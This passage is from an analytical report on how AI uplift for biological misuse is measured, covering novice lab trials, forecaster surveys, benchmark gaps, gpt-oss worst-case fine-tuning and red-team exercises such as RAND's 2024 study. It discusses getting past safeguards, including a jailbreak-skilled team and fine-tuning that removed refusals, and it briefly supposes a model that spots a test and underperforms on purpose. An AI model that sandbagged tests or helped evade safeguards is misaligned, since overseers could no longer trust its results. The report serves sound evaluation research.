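In percentage points, the models' apparent benefit was greatest for cell culture, where the researchers had expected them to help least. People traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor because it involves sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The researchers had expected the models to help most with the second core task, much of which participants could work out at a computer, but the models gave no measurable help with it.

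More than half of the novices managed cell culture without a model or a teacher, though it should have been the hardest of the three tasks if tacit knowledge were the main barrier. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that cell culture is difficult for untrained people. They also say the success rate was much higher than anticipated, though it was close to the 53% they had estimated when planning the trial.

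Hands-on skill still seems to have mattered. At least 17 people failed the second core task after making a workable choice. Fewer than one in five people in either arm succeeded at the third core task, and practical difficulties may explain much of that. People also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so they could acquire tacit knowledge by practising. Novices probably lacked both practical skill and reliable advice, and the original analysis seems to have attributed too many failures to practical skill.

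### Poor elicitation or weak models?

If the models gave wrong advice, they may have been unable to give better advice, or the participants may have failed to get it from them. In the second case, the models were more dangerous when used by skilled people than the null result suggests.

The transcript analysis gives some support to both explanations. It found that 2026 models no longer make certain mistakes, which points to weaknesses in the earlier models. But mid-2025 models struggled particularly with low-quality prompts, which implies that better prompts could sometimes have got better answers from the same models. On written virology questions, models working alone have also outscored novices who used models, so novices seem not to get the full benefit of a model's ability.

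For novices, the two explanations partly overlap. Someone who doesn't know which details matter needs a model that prompts for them or infers them. A model that answers well only when the question is good is therefore of little use to novices, but may be very useful to specialists. A newer model that handles vague questions well could help novices much more, even if its knowledge of biology were no greater.

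The trial's data can't show how much of the result was due to poor elicitation and how much to the models' own limits, since everyone in the treatment arm had the same training and could use the same models. A trial could separate the two by giving one group of novices longer training, or an expert to write their prompts, while another group used the same models without that help. Poor elicitation would be the main explanation if the first group did much better, and the models' limits would be if both groups did badly.

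### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a result more favorable to AI assistance, but it was too small to be conclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1. Each person could make two attempts.

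On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, the gap had narrowed to one person, as four people with o1 and three without it had finished. Laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for three people with o1 and two without it.

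The pilot is more useful for its observations. During trial runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to written answers from o1 seemed to solve that problem, but participants complained that o1's answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the work down. Extra information, even when correct, can therefore make a model less useful to a beginner.

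The pilot's lower bound is also doubtful. Three confirmed successes out of five would normally support a lower bound of about 19% on the success rate, for a task much easier than Active Site's core sequence. But an expert stepped in whenever a participant got stuck, sometimes by helping to write a prompt, so novices with only the model might do worse.

### What forecasters expected

While the Active Site trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute began working with the team to find out what result people expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Each estimated how many novices would complete the core sequence.

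| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well novices would do and how much models would help. The trial gives good reason to reject these forecasts for the treatment arm. Even if the true success rate had been 16%, as the median superforecaster expected, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been only about 0.4%.

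The virologists made the least accurate forecasts of success rates, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it is to learn. Their forecasts of the relative benefit of AI were closer. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, which matches the trial's pooled estimate of 1.32, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. This is weak evidence that virologists understood the benefit of AI better, because the groups were small and dividing one median by another is a rough way to recover a group's opinion.

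Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely it was that an accident or attack would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Three months later, they told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

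Such a small change makes sense if the forecasters saw the trial as evidence about one kind of attacker using one generation of models. They would have reacted more strongly to a positive result. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. It rose to 1.3% when the imagined success rate with models was 50%.

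### Trials with newer models

No one has reported results from a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial, and the first one provides a baseline for comparison. Organising the first trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to the essay one of its organisers wrote for METR.

After learning the 2025 result, forecasters expected about 7% of novices to complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts may be too low. The forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues published their transcript analysis, and the generous estimate above reaches 11% by correcting only one step of one task. But better advice on that step would not help people who then failed at the lab work.

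Developers have also continued to test models without human participants. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI designed it to include the failed experiments and ambiguous images that it says earlier benchmarks may miss. Novices most need good advice in these situations, so the benchmark is more relevant to uplift than a test of textbook knowledge. But the benchmark gives agents the data directly, whereas a model advising a novice depends on that person to notice that something has gone wrong, take a usable photograph and ask about it.

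## How far below the model's full ability do trial results fall?

The Active Site trial could not separate the models' limits from the participants' difficulty in using them. Separating the two is easier with written tasks, because researchers can give the same questions to a model on its own and compare the scores. In most such comparisons, models working alone have beaten people who had models to help them. Better tools, repeated attempts and further training can raise a model's score further, and people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A trial result can therefore be well below what a model can be made to do, but the gap varies too much between tasks to adjust every result by the same amount.

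### Novices against standalone models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers. Fifty-seven people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on eight sets of "in silico" tasks, meaning tasks done on a computer instead of in a laboratory.

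Ten of the 57 participants, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered all the short questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program in Python and did longer coding tasks, typically one each, with or without models. Most short questions had a 90-minute limit, while the longest task allowed 13 hours. Participants working with models could use several together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

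Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were roughly three and a half times as likely to answer correctly. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with models if accuracy without them was exactly 5%.

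The table gives results for six of the eight sets. A dash marks a figure that the study's text doesn't state.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Standalone models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 49.2% (best) | 32.5% |
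| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% (best) | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 21.1% (best) | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored about half as high as a standalone model. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, they scored 18 percentage points lower. Both standalone scores appear to come from the best model, which participants could not have identified in advance. The gap to an average model would be smaller. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where Zhang and colleagues give the average score for standalone models, there was no gap.

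Novices beat the best standalone model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions, but the evidence for this is thin. They list only 18 questions for this set, so one right answer would add about 5.6 percentage points and could account for most of the lead. Some participants also found questions from the set posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

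Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models didn't help. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the work a model could have done for them.

The comparison with experts also needs some care, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while novices had up to 90. The short-answer results come from only ten novices.

### Why novices fell behind

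A novice who pasted each question into the best model and submitted its answer would have matched that model's score. Participants often asked for answers directly, but they also overruled the models or had to choose between models that disagreed. Most tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but this is only a correlation, because nobody assigned participants to defer more or less.

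Participants were also poor judges of their own answers. When they were 100% confident, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35%. A novice who can't tell when an answer is wrong will sometimes replace a good answer with a bad one.

Some participants had previously evaluated language models or written prompts professionally, so inexperience with AI doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Weak incentives may have contributed. Most people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to persist or to cheat.

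Copying the model's answer to a written question takes almost no time or money, so it fits any realistic budget. The model's score on its own is therefore also a lower bound on what it can be made to do, and a higher one wherever the model outscores the novices. A developer running a planning trial could get this second bound with little extra work by having the model write a plan by itself and mixing it in with the participants' plans before the blinded graders score them.

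In real work, however, nobody supplies a well-formed question. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised version of LAB-Bench, shows that the format matters even when models work alone. It requires models to write their own answers, and often to find or read the relevant documents first. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original benchmark, depending on the model. A standalone score on multiple-choice questions may therefore overstate what people could achieve in practice by using the model better.

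### Was accuracy too low to matter?

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post that its author drafted with help from an AI model, argues that novices' absolute competence stayed low despite the headline figure of 4.16. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so they still got most answers wrong. The numbers are correct, and they are a good reason not to treat a large ratio as evidence of expertise.

But 17% understates how well novices did with models, since they scored higher than that on every task set in the table. Zhang and colleagues got 17% by statistically adjusting for variability. The adjusted figure probably reflects performance on a typical question, whereas easy questions raise the plain average.

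Strict scoring also kept accuracy low. On three of the sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, each question presented between four and ten statements, and participants had to select every correct one and no incorrect ones. Suppose that a question has six statements, and that someone has the same independent chance of judging each one correctly. A score of 27.7% on whole questions then implies a success rate on individual statements of

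$$0.277^{1/6} = 0.81$$

By the same calculation, novices without models judged 61% of statements correctly and experts judged 78%, where guessing would give 50%. By this measure, the models raised novices from slightly better than guessing to about expert level. These percentages are only illustrative, because real questions vary in length and the statements are not independent. How useful partial correctness is depends on the work, since one wrong judgement can ruin an experiment.

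*Novice Uplift?* goes too far with another objection, that only Long-Form Virology had any serious potential for misuse and the other tasks therefore provide little evidence about bioweapons. According to Reflection, biosecurity experts chose the subject matter of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test for its potential relevance to weapons, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers methods that could be used for harm but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Models raised novices' scores on both tests.

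The objection applies more strongly to the study's conclusion about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and infer that safeguards barely hinder misuse. But mild questions rarely trigger a safeguard, and the figure only means that participants didn't mention a problem in their written comments. It also corresponds to 69 out of 77, and the study had fewer than 77 people, so some were probably counted more than once. When the researchers tested four models on Long-Form Virology without human participants, two refused most or all of the requests.

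### The Virology Capabilities Test

The gap between novices using models and models working alone seems wider on the Virology Capabilities Test. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. The models therefore scored 27 to 33 points higher than the assisted novices.

Only part of that gap is due to how people used the models. The novices had models from mid-2025, while the standalone scores come from models available in spring 2026. Some of the difference therefore reflects progress between generations, which better prompting of the older models could not have matched. The questions also differ. The experts took only portions of the full 322-question test, and Zhang and colleagues used 60 questions.

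SecureBio has since revised the test. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, and Reflection used the 107 that don't require an image. The best of 13 open-weight models scored 56.4% on these, while experts scored 21.1%. The model's score is within the range Hindustan Times gave for the leading models, but the two results are not directly comparable because the questions changed.

A clean measurement would use the same questions and the same models in both the novice trial and the automated test. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench results come close, so their gaps of 24 and 18 points are a better guide than the 27 to 33 points above.

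### Medical advice

A much larger study outside biosecurity, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), found an even wider gap. The researchers gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do next, such as whether to seek urgent care. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source the participant preferred.

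| Task | Models alone | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant conditions | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choosing what to do next | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group at identifying conditions or choosing what to do. The models alone identified the right conditions almost every time. They outscored the people using them by at least 60 percentage points on identifying conditions and at least 12 on choosing what to do. An uplift trial that reported only the difference from the control group would have found that the models gave no help.

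Bean and colleagues attribute the failure to the interaction between users and models. They also found that neither medical knowledge tests nor conversations with simulated patients predicted it, so a developer can't assume that a simulated novice will make the same mistakes as a real one.

These three models date from 2024, and current models may be better at asking for missing information, so a new trial could find a smaller gap. Medical advice also differs from weapons work, where a determined person could spend months on a problem rather than a single conversation. The result is mainly evidence of how large the gap can be. The trial had almost 1,300 participants, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

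### Repeated attempts

A model's score when tested alone can also fall well short of what it can be made to do. Zhang and colleagues tested models on the short-answer sets with a plain prompt and no worked examples. A more determined user could ask again, give the model tools or train it further.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of producing a correct answer on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one correct answer in 20 attempts is

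$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} = 0.64$$

If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a test that allowed one attempt would measure a 5% success rate, while someone who asked 20 times would get at least one correct answer 64% of the time. They would still have to recognise it, because picking one of the 20 answers at random would give them only a 5% chance of being right.

Most people would fall between these extremes. The table assumes that a user reads the answers in order, never rejects a correct one, and acts on the first that seems right.

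| Share of wrong answers that the user mistakes for right | Chance of acting on a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| One in ten | 33% |
| Half | 10% |
| All | 5% |

A checker who catches nine out of ten wrong answers still loses about half the benefit of repeated attempts. Repeated attempts therefore help experts more than novices, who are worse at spotting errors. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed participants in Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

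Attempts are also rarely independent, because a model that lacks a fact on one attempt will usually lack it on the next. If a model always answers the same 5% of questions correctly and always fails the other 95%, its average is still 5%, but 20 attempts would gain nothing over one.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who worked at OpenAI, tested whether repeated attempts help the company's open-weight model gpt-oss. They used majority voting, in which the model answers many times and the most common answer is chosen, and found no improvement on two biology tests. Voting doesn't require a way to check answers, but it helps only if the right answer is already the most common one, so it could never find a right answer that appears once in 20 attempts.

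Repeated attempts are much more useful in cybersecurity competitions, where a computer can confirm success immediately. Even there, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 27 would be enough. The difference suggests that some challenges were close to impossible for the model.

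Such a quick check is seldom possible in biology. A user can collect 20 written answers in minutes but may need weeks in a laboratory to find out which of them works. The 64% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what repetition can add when errors show up immediately, but it is a poor estimate for work that only an experiment can test.

### Agents and specialist software

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it use tools and work through a task in several steps. Agents matter for elicitation because they can do work that users would have to do themselves in a chat window. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. Developers have long since replaced the models tested, so the finding is better evidence that such gaps can occur than of their size today.

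A newer RAND assessment, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models as agents with web access on biological research software, which usually takes expertise to run. The researchers first asked the agents which program suited a given job. The multiple-choice version listed 53 programs, so random guessing would rarely have been right.

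Many of the seven models scored at or near 80% when the question only described what the program should do. All seven did worse on separate questions that placed the job within a realistic project. Models from some developers often refused these questions, or a content filter blocked them, but scores also dropped for models that answered nearly every question. Realistic context also made tasks harder in *LABBench2*.

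The researchers then asked the agents to run two programs on simple exercises. The agents often succeeded, but most did not succeed every time. They tended to fail because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail sometimes helped, but on one exercise many models seemed to do worse with it. The extra information probably didn't address the agents' mistakes.

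A knowledgeable user may give the model more information and get a worse result, which complicates the idea that testers can approach a model's full ability by steadily improving their prompts. Testers have to try several approaches and can't be sure they have found the best one. Lee and colleagues conclude that even people with deep biological knowledge may struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told.

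RAND's assessment had no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift. The researchers also judged whether the agents followed a sensible procedure, not whether the output would work in a laboratory. An agent can see that a program has crashed and run it again, so repeated attempts should reduce such failures. But a program that runs without crashing may still produce a useless design, and neither the agent nor a novice would notice. Refusals also lowered some scores.

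### A worst-case test of an open-weight model

Further training is the most demanding form of elicitation. It matters especially for open-weight models, whose developers cannot stop users from modifying them. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI used its own training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues, who reported this work, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

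The researchers compared the biology version with the released model, other open-weight models and OpenAI's o3. The largest change was on a set of questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the biology version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the biology version scored below the 54% expert baseline, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this task.

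The modified version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. Across four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had web access. The researchers didn't give the other models the same additional training, so the comparison probably favors gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified versions did not reach "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

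Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its using a web browser. In cybersecurity, where the model hadn't refused and browsing rarely helped, the extra training barely changed the scores. None of the other elicitation methods they tried there added more than four percentage points.

These results are some evidence that not every model has a lot of hidden ability. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before release, so there may have been little left for further training to bring out. The results also suggest that a test with a helpful-only model and web access already captures much of what such an attacker could gain. If so, a trial with people may fall short of the model's full ability more because participants use the model poorly than because it lacks additional training.

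But the tests covered only one model and involved no human users. Wallace and colleagues set out to estimate "the ceiling for adversarial misuse", and they acknowledge they may have fallen short of it. Their training dataset was small and patchy and their tools were simple, so better data or more elaborate software could have raised the scores further. Their figures are still a lower bound, though a much tighter one than a single test of the released model would provide.

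All these methods also depend on the model doing its best. If a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, its results could fall far below its full ability despite strong elicitation.

### Gains after release

After a release, the model *m* and the task *t* stay the same, but the set of strategies *E(B)* grows as people discover new ones and as existing ones come within the budget *B*. Old strategies normally remain available, so the maximum performance can rise but not fall. The original trial result therefore remains a valid lower bound, but the gap between it and the maximum can grow.

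Suppose 30% of participants complete a task in a trial, the best strategy available at the time would reach 40%, and the developer's threshold is 50%. The developer correctly concludes that the model is below the threshold. A year later, the model is unchanged, but better tools allow practised users to reach 60%. The 30% is still a valid lower bound, but the developer's conclusion is now wrong.

Researchers have measured such a shortfall in medicine. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two trials that used the same diagnostic cases and scoring rules. In the first trial, from 2024, doctors with GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources.

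In a later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then combined the two assessments into a summary. Doctors using this method scored between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources. Their advantage was 7 to 10 points, up from 2 in the earlier trial and roughly half of GPT-4's lead when it worked alone. *Six misconceptions* attributes the improvement to the change in how doctors and the model worked together, since the model was the same. Differences between the doctors in the two trials could explain part of the improvement, but this is less likely because each trial had its own control group.

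The improvement came from a redesigned procedure, not months of practice, so someone could have found it as early as the day of release. Anyone who built the procedure into an app would give every user the benefit at once. Gains after release may therefore come in jumps, when a good tool appears, rather than slowly as individuals learn.

Biology has no equally direct measurement. The trials described above have mostly compared successive models, or one model with the internet, rather than the same model used by people with increasing amounts of practice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with models improved during a session on most task sets, while people with only the internet made little progress. On Long-Form Virology, however, the scores of people with models fell slightly over time. The overall pattern suggests that short time limits lower the treatment arm's scores more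 than the control arm's, but it is weak evidence about what months of experience would add.

A developer could measure the change by repeating a standalone test of an old model whenever substantially better tools appear. This would cost far less than a new trial with people, but it would miss any improvement in users' own skill. Repeating the human trial with the same model would capture the effects of both better tools and more skilled users, if the researchers recruited people whose experience with AI was typical for that year.

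Gains from using a model better are different from gains from newer models. According to Hindustan Times, four new frontier models with better biological capabilities appeared in the six months it took Active Site to publish its trial results. SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the trial's transcripts also found that 2026 models no longer made some of the earlier models' mistakes. These advances don't widen the gap between the trial's results and the full ability of the mid-2025 models, because they belong to different models, but they do make the results less relevant to anyone who can get access to the newer ones.

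As tools and techniques improve, trial results fall further below what the model can be made to do. How long this matters depends on who controls the model. If it runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it when a new technique makes it more dangerous. If it is an open-weight model, anyone who has kept a copy can use it with new tools and techniques as they appear.

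## What can a one-off red-team exercise show?

Red-team exercises leave far more to the testers than uplift trials and benchmarks do, which give everyone the same task and score the results by the same rules. Usually, a developer gives a few experts access to one checkpoint for days or weeks and asks them to look for dangerous assistance. The experts then hand over examples of what the model wrote, or an opinion about how worrying it is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, describes the experts' role as simulating an adversary.

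One good example proves that a model can produce something dangerous, but it is far weaker evidence of how much the model would help an attacker. A red-team exercise that finds no such example proves very little.

### Testing a model and testing its safeguards

Some red-team exercises test what a model can do, and others test whether its safeguards stop people from using that ability. Suppose a tester asks a released model ten difficult questions and it refuses all ten. The safeguards worked, but the tester has learned almost nothing about whether the model could answer the questions. If the tester gets past the safeguards and the answers are correct, the exercise has shown both that the safeguards can fail and that the model has the ability. Wrong answers would show only that the safeguards can fail.

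Government testers examine both capabilities and safeguards. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated the chemical and biological capabilities of OpenAI's models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has red-teamed the safeguards in products including ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater resistance makes the model's help harder to obtain, but that help could have become more dangerous at the same time.

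### RAND's 2024 exercise

The best-documented biological red-team exercise is unusual because it had a control group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how RAND organised researchers into 15 small teams, called cells, to play attackers. The main comparison used 12 cells, three for each of four scenarios about different kinds of non-state group. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

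Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined each plan's biological and operational scores into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, which penalises plans that are strong on one and very weak on the other. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets √(5 × 1) ≈ 2.2, rather than the ordinary average of 3.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
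|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than the four without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

The scores in the table give a standard error of about 0.46 for the difference, and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points. The exercise is therefore fair evidence that these models did not raise the average plan's score by a full point, but it could easily have missed an increase of half a point. Mouton and colleagues say that they could have detected a change of about one point. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. That may be too low, because the required sample normally grows with the inverse square of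 the effect, and (1.0/0.22)² is about 21.

Mouton and colleagues go further and conclude that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. They had some support for this. No plan, with or without a model, scored in the range they called satisfactory, and they found nothing in the chat logs that gave teams with models a meaningful advantage. But RAND tested both models only with their safeguards in place. Model A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to the internet. Model B refused less often, but its users lost time checking its answers. The result is therefore evidence about how useful two products were in 2023, and only weak evidence about what the underlying models could have done.

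The three remaining cells, which all used model B in the third scenario, show how much the result depends on the testers. The ordinary cell scored 3.24. A cell with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 1.25, the lowest of all 15. After seeing the others struggle, RAND added a cell of people skilled at getting round safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all. Only four experts marked its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average, so it might otherwise have come second. RAND attributes this cell's success to careful reading of the scientific literature and says the model contributed little.

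If RAND had given model B to only one team in that scenario, as many developers would, it could have reported any of these three results. Readers would probably have attributed the difference to the model, although it came mostly from the people.

RAND's null result was also soon out of date. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* quotes a 2025 RAND report's finding that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development". The two findings are compatible because they concern different models.

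### The MIT classroom exercise

An earlier exercise had no control group and led to a much more alarming conclusion. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour to see whether the chatbots would help non-experts cause a pandemic. The paper is based on what each group reported at the end of the hour.

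Soice and colleagues' exercise is too limited to support their conclusion that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. No group used search engines alone, so the exercise can't show how much of the material participants would have found in an hour of ordinary searching. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices while using the chatbots on a shared computer, which makes it harder to tell where an idea came from. Each group had access to several chatbots, so the result can't be attributed to any one model. No one tried to complete a plan, let alone carry one out.

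Soice and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the study a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records, and say that the chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process.

The MIT and RAND exercises, held within months of each other, measured different things, though their results seem to conflict. In the MIT exercise, chatbots readily discussed dangerous subjects with people who had no training. RAND found that teams with access to such answers did not write noticeably better plans than teams that looked things up for themselves. These findings can both be true if a competent searcher could have found most of what the chatbots provided, although RAND's researchers were probably better at searching than the MIT participants.

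### What expert testers told the press in 2026

Developers usually publish only a few lines about their own red-team exercises, in a system card. In April 2026, some of the experts who do this work gave a fuller account in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release and was badly shaken by its answers. He would not name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought them insufficient. Some of the experts hired for such tests gave the newspaper more than a dozen chatbot conversations, including some with publicly available models.

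Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google added that the conversations with its chatbot came from an earlier model, and that its biologists had reviewed them and judged the information harmless and already public. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said plausible-sounding text was very different from what a person would need to act.

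The experts and the companies were partly arguing about different questions. A transcript can prove that a model will produce a certain kind of answer, but without a baseline it can't show whether the answer was already public. Researchers could find out by asking similar people to assemble the same material with a search engine in the same time, but The New York Times does not report that either side did so. Google's reply isn't decisive, because public facts may be scattered among hundreds of papers, and finding and selecting them may be the help that an attacker needs. An expert's alarm isn't decisive either, because an expert can notice and fill gaps in an answer that might stop a novice.

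The conversations are also a selection, and readers do not know how many the experts collected. A dozen alarming transcripts out of 20 would be very different evidence from a dozen out of 2,000. The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists, one of whom, Jens Kuhn, thought that some of the logistical material could help skilled biologists refine a plan. His informed opinion is useful, but no one measured the uplift. Futurism described the instructions given to Relman as "viable", although The New York Times reports no test of whether they would work.

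### Why a single exercise is hard to generalise from

The most serious weakness, and a common one, is the lack of a comparison group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* points out that red-team reports rarely measure what motivated people could do with conventional tools. It also criticises the habit of ending an exercise as soon as harmful content appears. Stopping there makes sense if the aim is to find holes in the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a user could have understood the answer, noticed its mistakes and acted on it.

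Time also limits these exercises. The MIT groups had an hour and RAND's cells had seven weeks, but a patient attacker could take much longer. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who worked on the classroom study, has been probing chatbots since 2023. He can try each new model and return to questions that failed before, which a tester hired for two weeks cannot do.

Testers also look where they expect to find something. A virologist will ask about virology and may never ask about logistics, while someone with a security background may do the opposite. RAND chose its four scenarios to avoid relying on a single prediction, but Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks often differ from the ones people predict. A capable model may reduce this problem a little. Relman said that the chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A tester can then find dangers they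 hadn't thought of, but only if the conversation happens to lead there.

Even a well-chosen test may have been run on a model that has since changed. The chatbot Relman tested was changed before its release because of what he found. Google said that its newest models would no longer answer some of the more serious questions in the published conversations. Such changes make a worrying finding less relevant to the new version, but the danger can remain because companies often leave older versions available. Sanderford told The New York Times that Anthropic does this deliberately in some cases because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. A reassuring finding can also become outdated if further training makes the final model more capable than the checkpoint that was tested.

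Outsiders can seldom check any of this. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since the transcripts may be dangerous, but a confidentiality agreement can also cover harmless facts, such as which model the experts tested and for how long. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticizes terse summaries that give others almost no chance of reproducing the work. Without the original requests, a second team can't tell whether a striking answer was typical. Language models can respond differently to the same words, so one transcript can't show whether a model gives such an answer every time or once in a hundred attempts.

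### What it means to find nothing

Suppose that testers hold 30 sessions with a model and none produces seriously dangerous help. If the true success rate per session is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} = 0.095$$

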